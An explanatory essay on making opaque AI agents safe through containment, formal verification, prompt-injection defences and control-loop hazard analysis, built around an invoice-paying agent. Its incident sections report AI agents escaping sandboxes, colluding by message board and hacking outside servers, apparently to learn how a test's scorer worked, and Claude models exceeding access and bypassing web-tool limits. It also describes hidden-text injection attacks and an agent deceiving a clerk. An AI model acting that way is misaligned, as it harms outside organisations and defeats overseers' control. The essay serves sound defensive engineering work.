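# Making Opaque AI Systems Safe by System Design Rather Than Internal Understanding

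## What it means to manage an AI system without understanding it

An opaque AI system, or black box, is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings nobody can explain well enough to predict what it will do. The main examples are the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots and software agents. There are two broad ways to make such a system safe. Interpretability researchers try to find the mechanisms inside it. Safety engineers follow an older practice. They assume the system will sometimes go wrong and design everything around it so that its mistakes do little harm, without trying to explain how it works inside.

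The engineers' approach depends on distinguishing the model, which is the trained network alone, from the system, which also includes the software, tools, permissions, monitors and people around it. A company may not know why a model produced a certain sentence and still know exactly what its bank will do with a payment order that lacks a second signature.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that can act through software as well as write text, to process its supplier invoices. The agent handles 100,000 invoices a year, or about 400 every working day. It reads suppliers' emails, matches each invoice to a purchase order and issues the payment. The company wants to prevent wrong payments, which include money sent to the wrong account, in the wrong amount, twice, or for goods nobody ordered. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 100 wrong payments a year.

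### Why the makers cannot explain their own models

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so someone can usually explain what any given line is for. Developers of a language model instead set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and feed it text. The network predicts the next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After enough repetition, the network can translate, write code and plan, but no one chose the steps it uses to do so. *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column by VandeHei and Allen for the news site Axios, quotes Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research on the difference from traditional software: "you're sort of growing it." Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in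 training are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for every word it writes, and that they "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers."

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) points out that people understand every step of the mathematics in a large language model but still cannot explain the behaviour of the whole. An engineer with all the weights can recompute any output exactly, but she has no shorter account from which she could predict what the model will do with an input nobody has tried. The paper also argues that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones that no set of human-readable rules can capture, because the expert systems of forty years ago relied on such rules and proved insufficient. That inference seems too quick, since the failure of one generation of hand-written rules hardly proves that no readable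 account exists.

Nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works. Researchers have worked out what a small network learned when trained on modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces), but *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) stresses how far that case is from the largest models. It notes that there is still no systematic mathematical theory of how big networks form internal concepts, or why some abilities appear abruptly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that present interpretability methods only partially explain the simpler processes. It remains a separate question whether better methods could remove the opacity altogether. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, says the behaviour of general-purpose models is often difficult to predict, "even for developers."

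The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US scientific advisory body, notes that a conventional component has a written specification of what it must do, while a learned component has only its training examples. No data set covers every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs. This assumption sometimes fails. Engineers found that one image classifier, built to tell bears from dogs, was relying on snow in the background as evidence for bears. Mathematical proof is little help, because the methods that can certify a network's behaviour cover narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so engineers are left with testing.

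### Opacity that better records would remove

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, propose a governance framework named LoBOX, based on the observation that some of the opacity in AI systems is avoidable. They call this accidental opacity, and its causes include poor interfaces, missing documentation and institutional secrecy. Per se, or irreducible, opacity comes from the complexity of the model itself, whose internal logic even an expert may not understand when it is fully accessible.

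The paper's example of accidental opacity is a welfare agency whose algorithm rejects applicants without giving reasons. An audit finds unclear language, missing documentation and no way to appeal. The agency then adds specific reasons for denial, references to the rules and an appeals process. The algorithm is as complicated as before, but applicants can now contest its decisions. The example of irreducible opacity is a model that flags lung abnormalities on chest X-rays and that its developers cannot interpret. The hospital restricts autonomous use of the model, documents every diagnostic decision and keeps a human expert available to patients. LoBOX has three stages: reduce accidental opacity, bound the irreducible opacity that remains, and base trust on the institutions that oversee the system.

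The invoice agent would have both kinds. Suppose a supplier complains of a missing payment and the company cannot tell which version of the model was running or which emails it had read. Decent logs would fix that. Now suppose the logs are perfect, and they show that the agent mistook a line in an email footer for a change of bank details. The company could have every log and all the model's weights and still not know why the agent acted on this footer after ignoring ten thousand others.

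Herrera and Calderón compare trust in AI to trust in vaccines, since citizens rely on public health institutions without knowing the biochemistry. The comparison is slightly too favorable to AI, because immunologists know a good deal about how vaccines work and no expert understands language models as well. A closer comparison is to drugs that were used without anyone understanding how they worked.

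### Medicine's unexplained drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to steady mood for more than fifty years, and why it works is still uncertain. In place of an explanation, doctors rely on randomised trials. Researchers assign patients by chance to receive a drug or not, so that the two groups differ on average only in the drug. A difference in outcomes is then evidence of the drug's effect, whatever the mechanism.

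Explanations have a poor record in medicine, which is a positive reason, and not only a grudging one, to manage AI systems without understanding them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer a supplement of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplement were developing more cancer and dying more often. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though most of those presumably had a plausible explanation for why they would work.

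But the precedent depends on three conditions. The product is fixed, so the trial's result applies to the tablet in the pharmacy, which is the same compound. The trials measure outcomes that matter to patients. And regulators approve the drug for a defined use. A well-known case from medical AI shows why the defined use matters. A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This was correct given its data, because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. The score was a sound forecast of who would die under the hospitals' usual treatment, but using it to decide who could safely go home could have killed people, even though the network's weights and accuracy would have been the same.

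An invoice agent doesn't meet these conditions well unless someone makes sure it does. The vendor may replace the model with a new version every few months. A trial on last year's invoices would test the agent against last year's frauds, but fraudsters adapt to defences faster than most diseases adapt to treatment. "Deal with our suppliers" is also a much less specific indication than "bipolar disorder."

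In medicine, a doctor normally checks an unexplained tool's output before it affects the patient. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, finds the case against autonomous black-box algorithms compelling but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. That case also applies to an agent that pays invoices on its own, so something else has to provide the check that a doctor provides in medicine.

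### Safe use of AI against safe AI

In a short position paper from October 2025, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby distinguish "safe AI," which aims to make the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI," which aims for a system that does no unacceptable harm with the model inside it. They observe that attention drifts towards the first aim as more of a system consists of AI, and they think safety requires the reverse. Both come from dependability engineering, the discipline behind safety-critical computing, where engineers must know how a system works, how it fails, and why it has the properties that matter, as well as testing it. In their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that nobody can have that knowledge of a learned component, so engineers should trust it as little as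 possible and have simpler components guard it.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider everything an LLM produces a "hallucination," since otherwise it would be a search engine over its training data. Later training suppresses the harmful and useless hallucinations, but this repairs the model only imperfectly because there are "huge numbers of individually rare defects."

Suppose, for illustration, that the invoice agent has 500 separate defects, each spoiling one invoice in 50,000, with no overlap. Together they spoil 1% of invoices, which causes 1,000 wrong payments a year. A test on 1,000 invoices would find about ten errors, nearly all from different defects. Even if the developers fixed all of those defects perfectly, the agent would still have about 490 left and would make about 980 wrong payments a year. A check at the point of payment could stop many of these without anyone knowing which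 defect caused them.

Bloomfield and Rushby end their paper by telling the field to "stop trying to align AI models," that is, to stop trying to make their behaviour match human intentions from within. Their argument is milder, since a few paragraphs earlier they call internal tuning "welcome and necessary" but insufficient. The milder position is also easier to defend. A better model leaves fewer errors for the checks to catch, but the case for safety should not depend on that improvement.

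### Why checking gets harder as AI does more

Bloomfield and Rushby place systems along a range, from those in which AI only perceives to those in which it does nearly everything. A company could build its invoice system at any point along this range.

Machines such as self-driving cars are at the near end, with a great deal of conventional engineering around the AI. Guards can be conventional software, or AI that differs from the AI they check. A geofence, which keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area, needs only a position and a map, but a guard against collisions has to detect what is on the road, which takes machine learning. The National Academies describe the same problem in the detectors that check whether a car is still in the conditions it was designed for, because a detector that relies on learned vision will make errors of its own. A model that processes invoices is easier to guard.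 It reads a scanned invoice and returns a supplier number, an amount and an order number, and ordinary code does the rest. If the model misreads a digit of the amount, the code will find that the amount does not match the purchase order.

Engineers build the next kind of system for one purpose, such as logistics. A specific purpose lets them list the hazards and work out how dependable each part must be. A company that makes 100,000 payments a year and can tolerate ten wrong ones needs an error rate of at most one in 10,000 after all checks.

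In systems that rely more on AI, a general-purpose LLM performs most of the task, with only a thin layer of software around it. People tend to expect the safeguards in these systems to be inside the LLM, where they share its faults. External checks often need AI too, but ordinary software can easily verify some answers that are hard to produce. For example, an LLM can work out that "60 reams" on an invoice means the "12 boxes of A4" on the order, which no simple rule does, and code can still check the total. Engineers can also run the model several times with slightly altered inputs, such as a different supplier's name on the same invoice, and see whether the decision changes.

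At the far end is a generic LLM with some prompts and the ability to do whatever a person at a computer might do. For such a system, even correctness is hard to define. Suppose a supplier writes that half a delivery arrived late, proposes a discount and mentions a new bank account. No database holds the right payment, so someone has to read the correspondence and judge it. If people reread everything, the company loses much of the saving it bought the agent for. If a second model does the reading, the email that fooled the first may fool it too. Investigators faced a similar problem after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VandeHei and Allen report that there was so much evidence the investigators had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents."

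Bloomfield and Rushby call for investment in checkers that may use AI, provided that they differ in design from the systems they watch and are "demonstrably more reliable." This looks like the weakest part of the argument. If nobody can demonstrate that an opaque model is reliable, it is not obvious how anyone could do so for an opaque checker. The best reply is probably that a checker can have a much narrower job, which developers can test far more thoroughly. For example, it might only have to detect whether an email asks for a change of bank details, while the system it watches decides what to pay.

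The invoice agent has another advantage. It reads and judges at the far end of the continuum, but its harmful act is a payment, which consists of an amount, an account and a reference to an order. Ordinary software can check all of those. Agents that write legal advice or run research projects offer no such narrow gate. (Bloomfield and Rushby also considered human-level AI remote; less than a year later OpenAI's president said that its new model could qualify, so the approach may have to cope with stronger models than they had in mind.)

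### The parts of the proposal

The full proposal has five parts, and it goes somewhat beyond Bloomfield and Rushby's paper.

Containment limits what a model's outputs can do in the world, whatever those outputs are. For example, if a bank accepts an agent's payments only to accounts on an approved list that the agent cannot edit, a persuasive email alone cannot get money sent anywhere else.

Coupling is how one part's behaviour affects another's, including how quickly and how strongly. An agent whose payments go out within seconds can repeat one mistake several hundred times in a morning, while a daily payment run leaves people time to notice it.

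Monitoring means checking what the system does while it runs, with the power to block an action, pass it to a person or switch to a simpler process. For a system that handles invoices, the simpler process might be a queue for the accounts department.

A stabilised design changes little, and only deliberately, so its past operation remains evidence of how it will behave in future. It serves the same purpose as the fixed compound in a drug. Two years of payments without errors are weak evidence about a payment system if the vendor replaced its model last week.

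Under managed alignment, the company keeps finding and correcting the ways in which the agent's payments depart from what it wanted, because suppliers, frauds and the company's own rules all change. This is consistent with the proposal's starting point, Bloomfield and Rushby's view that aligning opaque models is intractable. By aligning, they mean making a model trustworthy from within, which managed alignment does not guarantee.

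## Containment: limiting what the system can do

Engineers in older industries contain dangerous equipment with fail-safes, devices that prevent harm even when the equipment malfunctions. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods fall into the core and stop the reaction. A pressure relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever caused the pressure to rise. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes containing AI agents in the same way. It also gives the example of processor memory protection, which keeps programs out of one another's memory whatever they attempt.

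These devices all work without anyone diagnosing the fault. The valve opens the same way whether the cause is a blocked pipe or a fire. This approach suits an opaque model because a company can usually list the things the model should never be able to do, even though nobody can list in advance all the ways it might go wrong.

A related rule in computer security, called least privilege, is that each program and person should have only the permissions their job requires. The invoice agent does not need to edit the supplier register, raise purchase orders or change its own spending limit, so its login should allow none of these. Combinations of permissions matter as much as single ones. An agent that can only pay against existing orders is fairly safe, as is one that can only draft orders, but an agent that can do both can create an order to justify its own payment.

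### Rules that software can check at the edge

A boundary property is a safety rule that software can check on actions crossing the system's boundary, without judging the model's reasoning. The rule may refer to the action, its details, its effect and the current state of the system, but it may not depend on what text means. Moon and Varshney argue that the most feared failures of agents are failures at this boundary. These include unauthorised network connections, theft of a model's weights, irreversible payments, destroyed files and tampering with monitors. An agent can plan any of these internally, but it has to act on something outside itself to carry one out.

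The invoice agent should be able to make a payment only if the supplier is registered and the sum is within an open order. Suppose the agent can request a payment only in the form Pay(k, x, o), where k is a supplier number, x a sum and o an order number. The payment software carries out the request only if k is in the register, o is an open order placed with k, and 0 < x ≤ r(o), where r(o) is the amount still unpaid on that order. It then reduces r(o) by x. Without this last step, the agent could pay a £10,000 order in full ten times, and every payment would pass the check.

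The software looks up the bank account in the register, which serves as the approved list of accounts mentioned earlier. The request contains no account number, so an agent that accepts a false change of bank details cannot specify the new account.

### Proving that the rule holds for any model

A programmer could write this check in an afternoon. It is much harder to be sure that no other path through the agentic framework, such as a retry after a network error, lets a payment through unchecked. The framework is the program that sends text to the model, interprets the reply and carries out the action. Unlike the model, it is ordinary code, so people can prove properties of it.

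Moon and Varshney do this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represent the model as an oracle, a procedure with no body that returns an action. The only information Dafny has about the action is its type, the fixed set of forms it can take, so the proof must work for every value of that type. This technique is usually called havoc. The proof holds whether the model is honest, broken, hostile or cleverer than its makers, because no step uses any fact about the model.

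When the framework receives action a in state s, it produces a boundary event e, such as a payment, and moves to a new state s′. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a statement that is true only of permitted steps. It limits what the framework does, so the agent may request anything. If the framework refuses a request, e is an event with no effect.

The proof compares two state machines. The abstract one is a short specification of safe behaviour, which a person can read from beginning to end. The concrete one describes how the framework actually operates, with its counters and records. Let s, e and Π be the states, events and policy of the specification, and t, f and Φ those of the concrete machine. The concrete machine refines the specification if there is a relation R that pairs their states, and a relation Q that pairs their events, such that:

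1. The starting states match: (s₀, t₀) ∈ R.
2. Whenever (s, t) ∈ R and the concrete machine can move from t to t′ on action a with event f, the specification can move from s to some s′ on the same action with some event e, where (s′, t′) ∈ R and (e, f) ∈ Q.
3. For each such pair of steps, Π(s, a, e, s′) implies Φ(t, a, f, t′).

For the invoice agent, the specification might store only the unpaid amount for each order, while the concrete machine might store a ledger of all past payments. R would then pair two states when each order's unpaid amount equals its total minus its payments in the ledger. If the code sent a payment during a retry without entering it in the ledger, the unpaid amount would no longer match the ledger, so condition 2 would fail and Dafny would reject the proof.

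The soundness theorem assumes that the specification satisfies Π at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and that the concrete machine refines it. It follows that in every run of the concrete machine,

Φ(tₙ, aₙ, fₙ, tₙ₊₁) holds for all n ≥ 0,

whatever chose the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The proof is a short induction. Take any run of the concrete machine. Its starting state matches the specification's, by condition 1. Condition 2 then lets us copy the run into the specification one step at a time, using the same actions. The copied run satisfies Π, because every run of the specification does, and condition 3 carries that safety back to the original.

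The theorem is a stronger claim than testing can support, because it covers every action on the menu. A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and a statistical bound covers only inputs drawn from a stated distribution. *Bounded Agents* (2026) addresses a similar question by experiment, which takes less work than a proof. For 609 pairs of tasks and attacks, the experimenters inserted the attacker's desired action directly into the agent's run, after its first legitimate action, as if the attacker had taken full control of the model. This measures the enforcement software separately from the model's own resistance, though only against those attacks.

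### A small framework and an empty guarantee

Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework that runs an agent's work as a graph of connected steps and whose interface has four kinds of action. The verified policy has three rules: the agent may read only files inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny then compiled the verified code into Python. When the researchers tested the Python code on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it let through only the permitted ones.

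Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (word fragments) per run, and Dafny checked the proof for each path in under three seconds. The models' opacity matters little for the proofs, because Dafny checks whether each one is valid. It matters more for the specifications, because Dafny cannot check whether a rule is the one that people wanted.

An experiment in the same paper shows how this can go wrong. The researchers gave one version of their pipeline access to the framework's code while it wrote the rules for an agent that looked up documents. The resulting specification required every entry in a list of tool calls to be an approved tool, but this agent recorded its document reads elsewhere, so the list was always empty and the rule was satisfied whatever the agent read. The specification passed all three automatic quality checks, and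 Dafny accepted the proof. A company could make the same mistake by proving that every entry in "payments" goes to a registered supplier when its software records urgent payments under "transfers."

PocketFlow is also about as easy a case as anyone could choose. Moon and Varshney say the real engineering test will be frameworks with dozens of actions and more complicated logic. How much the interface permits matters even more than the size of the code. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command," the proof still holds, but it guarantees almost nothing, because the system can do nearly any harm through that action.

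### The assumption that carries the guarantee

The theorem is about events in a mathematical model of the framework. To apply it to the world, Moon and Varshney must assume what they call effect exclusivity, which means that every external effect available to the agent passes through the checked interface. If the agent's computer also stores a password for the company's bank, and the agent can run a program that uses it, the agent can transfer money without going through the interface, even if every payment made through the interface follows the payment rule.

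The proof does not cover faults beneath the framework, in the operating system, the Python software that runs the code, or the hardware. Moon and Varshney cite a Linux flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade and let ordinary programs gain administrator powers. They therefore recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach. People still have to trust the policy, the relations that pair the two machines, Dafny itself, and the small piece of code that turns the model's output into a typed action.

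### Wrong payments that pass the check

If effect exclusivity holds and the payment rule has no bugs, the company is safe from some wrong payments but not others.

| Wrong payment | Stopped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To an account given in a fraudulent email | Yes | The account comes from the register |
| For goods nobody ordered | Yes | There is no open order |
| For more than the order allows | Yes | The sum exceeds the unpaid amount |
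| Full price for a partial delivery | No | The sum is still within the order |
| A £4,000 invoice paid twice on a £10,000 order | No | £8,000 is still within the order |
| To the wrong one of two registered suppliers | No | Both have open orders |
| To a fraudster whose bank details staff entered in the register | No | The register itself is wrong |

More rules would close some of these gaps. The software could require a delivery record from the warehouse before any payment, which would catch the partial delivery. It could also refuse to pay the same invoice number twice, but the agent reads that number off the invoice, and a simple program would treat "INV-104" and "INV 104" as different invoices. Each new rule works only if the software can check against a record that the agent cannot write.

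If the payment rule stopped nine in ten of the 1,000 wrong payments a year in the earlier example, 100 would remain, ten times as many as the company can tolerate. Containment is much better at limiting the worst case. If open orders total £2 million, even an agent under an attacker's complete control can pay out at most £2 million, all of it to the accounts of registered suppliers, from whom the company could probably recover most of it.

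The rule also does nothing about payments that ought to happen. An agent that never pays anyone satisfies it completely.

Truthfulness is even harder to enforce. Suppose the agent is allowed to message the accounts department, and it writes that a supplier has confirmed a delivery by telephone. Software can check the message's recipient and length, but not whether the call took place, because neither the action nor the system's records show that. If the company kept a log of calls, software could check that there was one, but not what the supplier said. For this reason, Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and non-deception from their method's scope and leave them to methods that examine what the model writes, such as the monitors discussed later.

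False statements can also weaken the containment. If a clerk believes the message about the delivery and increases the open order, the agent's next payment will pass the check. The agent can then get around the boundary through the clerk, whose decisions a proof about the software does not cover.

### Separating instructions from data

Unlike the payment rule, CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes into account where the agent got its figures. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent was only supposed to read. For example, an attacker might add a line of white text to an invoice, telling the agent to forward the whole supplier list to an outside address.

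CaMeL divides the work between two models. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay the invoices that arrived today. A planning model, which sees only this trusted request, writes a short program that fetches today's invoices, extracts the supplier and sum from each, and pays them. A second model reads the invoices and returns the values, but it has no tools. The hidden line about the supplier list now has no effect, because the program has no step for forwarding anything and the model that reads the line cannot act on it. The attacker can no longer change the program's sequence of steps, which programmers call its control flow.

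The attacker can still affect the data, for instance by putting a false sum on the invoice, so the interpreter that runs the program labels every value with its origin. Before each tool call, it checks whether the policy allows values from that origin. A policy might block any payment if the recipient's details came from an email.

CaMeL assumes more than containment verification does because it trusts the planning model's program. It therefore protects mainly against hostile documents, whereas Moon and Varshney allow for a hostile model. But CaMeL can enforce rules about a value's history that a check on the payment alone could not enforce.

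Researchers usually test such defences on the AgentDojo benchmark. According to *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), it has 97 realistic tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work, each paired with injection attacks. According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all of the attacks while performing ordinary tasks about as well. In *SecureClaw* (2026), however, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59.

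In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policy checks. It completed 67% to 71% of the ordinary tasks without the checks, depending on the model, and 37.5% with them. These results come from researchers with a competing design, and the banking suite has only 16 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the checks fairly clearly reduce the share of ordinary tasks CaMeL completes.

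The same runs suggest that CaMeL stops most attacks by separating the planner from the documents. With the policy checks off, only five of about 620 attacks succeeded, and with them on, none did. In about two thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a step that would never appear in the plan, so the separation was enough to stop it. On this benchmark, the checks roughly halved the agent's usefulness to stop five attacks. They probably matter more in practice, because the benchmark is older than CaMeL and an attacker who knew the design would target the data rather than the plan.

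The checks block so many ordinary tasks because those tasks require acting on untrusted information. Invoices come from outside the company, for example, so a policy that refused all sums from outside documents would block every invoice payment. Garby and colleagues' agent handles this with endorsement, an explicit statement in the program that a certain untrusted value may be used for a certain purpose. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both runs were of the same task, which told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different request for payment.

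Garby and colleagues regard this as the limit of defences based on where data comes from, and note that CaMeL's designers had excluded the same case from the threats they meant to address. It is a corner case in a benchmark, but the invoice agent's whole job is to follow payment instructions in documents. The purchase order helps because it allows a much narrower endorsement, in which a sum from an untrusted invoice becomes acceptable once ordinary code has compared it with an order the agent cannot edit.

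Even the labelling is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter marks a variable as secret only when a line that changes it runs, so an attacker can learn something from the fact that a line did not run. They built their own agent in a language that prevents such leaks, except through the endorsements and whatever an observer learns when a program fails to finish. They proved this with the proof checker Lean.

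### Isolation that OpenAI assumed in July 2026

Most agents today run in sandboxes that engineers have tested and believe to be sound, but have not proved to be. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox its agents escaped from in July 2026.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had given the agents no internet access and intended them to work separately. But their sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and this service had internet access so that it could download the packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

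METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a sense of the scale. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. (How behaviour spreads from one agent to another is a question for the section on coupling.)

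In Moon and Varshney's terms, effect exclusivity failed. OpenAI had restricted what each sandbox could reach directly, but an agent could also cause effects through the shared service. The incident shows why least privilege has to cover whatever an agent can get other programs to do on its behalf, as well as what its own login allows.

People also missed warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On July 5, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and later rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders handling that incident did not know how significant the communication was, and the evaluations resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, but no security alert led OpenAI to the activity until July 19. The company's monitors of model reasoning were not running on these evaluations.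 OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

This explanation of why the barriers failed comes from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the effectiveness of the safeguards was outside the scope of the investigation. OpenAI has since said it is separating its sandboxes further and adding network controls, so that breaking into one service does not by itself give access to the internet.

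The incident also qualifies one of Moon and Varshney's main claims, that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. The theorem holds for more capable models, but its central assumption is that no unlisted route exists, and such models are better at finding any that do. A company that relies on containment therefore has to search for unlisted routes at least as hard as its models might. For the invoice agent, this means listing every service it can reach, such as the mail server or the PDF converter, and working out what each can do.

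### Anthropic's misconfigured tests and suspended web access

In the OpenAI case, the agents had to find unknown flaws, but isolation can also fail because somebody chose the wrong setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the cases. It then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious. Trying to connect to an outside site before each test would probably have revealed the mistake with almost no effort.

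Anthropic has since reviewed its test environments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports further sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases, in which Claude was using real websites. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts them in four categories: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

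The form is the most instructive of these examples for containment. Ordering a brochure and reporting a crime can both involve the same type of action, submitting a form, so a rule about types of action cannot allow one and block the other. Someone would have to list the permitted sites and forms one by one, which is feasible for an agent with a narrow job but not for one meant to use the whole web.

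Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This is a blunt use of least privilege, and it makes the tests less like the work that many agents do. The invoice agent would lose very little without live web access, because it doesn't need a browser. If a supplier publishes its invoices only on a website, a small program with access to that one site can download them for the agent to read. The company would then have to check what else the agent's requests could make that program do.

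## Coupling: how the parts affect one another

Every helper program that a company connects to its agent adds another way for the system to go wrong, because parts that each work can interact to cause an accident. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, and software that shut off the descent engines once it had landed. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors gave a false signal. This was expected of such sensors, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no component had failed. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe several accidents like this one in *STPA Handbook* and ask after each which component failed.

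In a milder case from the same book, a car rental firm in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the device, a problem that no test of a car on land would have revealed. The cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived.

### Complexity and tight coupling

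The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He thought systems are prone to them when they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, with little slack to absorb it.

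*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives a dam as an example of a system that is tightly coupled but simple. If it breaks, nobody can stop the consequences, but everyone can see what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three of these failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the core melted.

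Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning rare but inevitable, and that society should abandon the most dangerous systems, scale them back or redesign them completely. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts his two features but finds his conclusion too pessimistic. It says the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which means adding spare parts and extra safety devices. Redundancy does make a system more complex. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

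But engineers can also simplify a system or decouple its parts. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors, restricted the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Their disagreement with Perrow seems smaller than it sounds, because he also recommends looser coupling and cites air traffic control as a system that achieved it.

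An opaque model makes any system more complex in Perrow's sense, because he lists "limited understanding" as a trait of complex systems. A company using the model can do little about that, but it has a lot of control over how tightly the system is coupled. An accounts department staffed by clerks is loosely coupled without anyone having planned it. An invoice can wait a few days, and a clerk may remember that the supplier went bankrupt. Perrow notes that loosely coupled systems often have such buffers by luck, while tightly coupled systems have only those their designers put in. A company that replaces its clerks with an agent may lose these buffers without noticing, because nobody listed them.

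### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, accidents happen when nothing enforces the constraints that keep a system safe, whether or not a part has failed. She analyses systems as control loops, in which a controller affects a process through control actions and receives feedback about the results. The controller also has a process model, which is its representation of the state of the process. The lander's software had a wrong process model, since it registered a landing that had not happened.

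Her hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Analysts list the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control loops, identify the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what might cause each one. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to the most advanced AI systems.

In the invoice system, the agent is the controller, a payment request is the control action, and the feedback comes from the ledger, the warehouse records and the bank statements. Suppose the company wants to prevent two hazards: paying money it does not owe (H1) and failing to pay a debt on time (H2). Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can be unsafe, and the agent could go wrong in all four.

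| Type of error | Unsafe action by the agent | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not acting | Does not request payment when a correct invoice falls due | H2 |
| Acting | Requests full payment when part of the delivery is missing | H1 |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | Requests payment before the warehouse has counted the goods | H1 |
| Stopping too soon or going on too long | Keeps a monthly payment running after the contract has ended | H1 |

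Every entry has to include a context, such as "before the warehouse has counted the goods", because a payment request is not dangerous in itself. The payment rule described earlier does nothing to prevent the error in the first row.

The last step of the analysis is the most useful one here. Suppose a delivery arrives with items missing. The warehouse software marks it "complete" when the lorry leaves, but staff don't count the goods until the next morning. The agent reads "complete" and requests the full sum. The payment software sends the money because the amount is within the open order. All three systems have met their specifications. The remedy is to make the payment software wait for the count, and analysts can find it without knowing anything about the model's weights.

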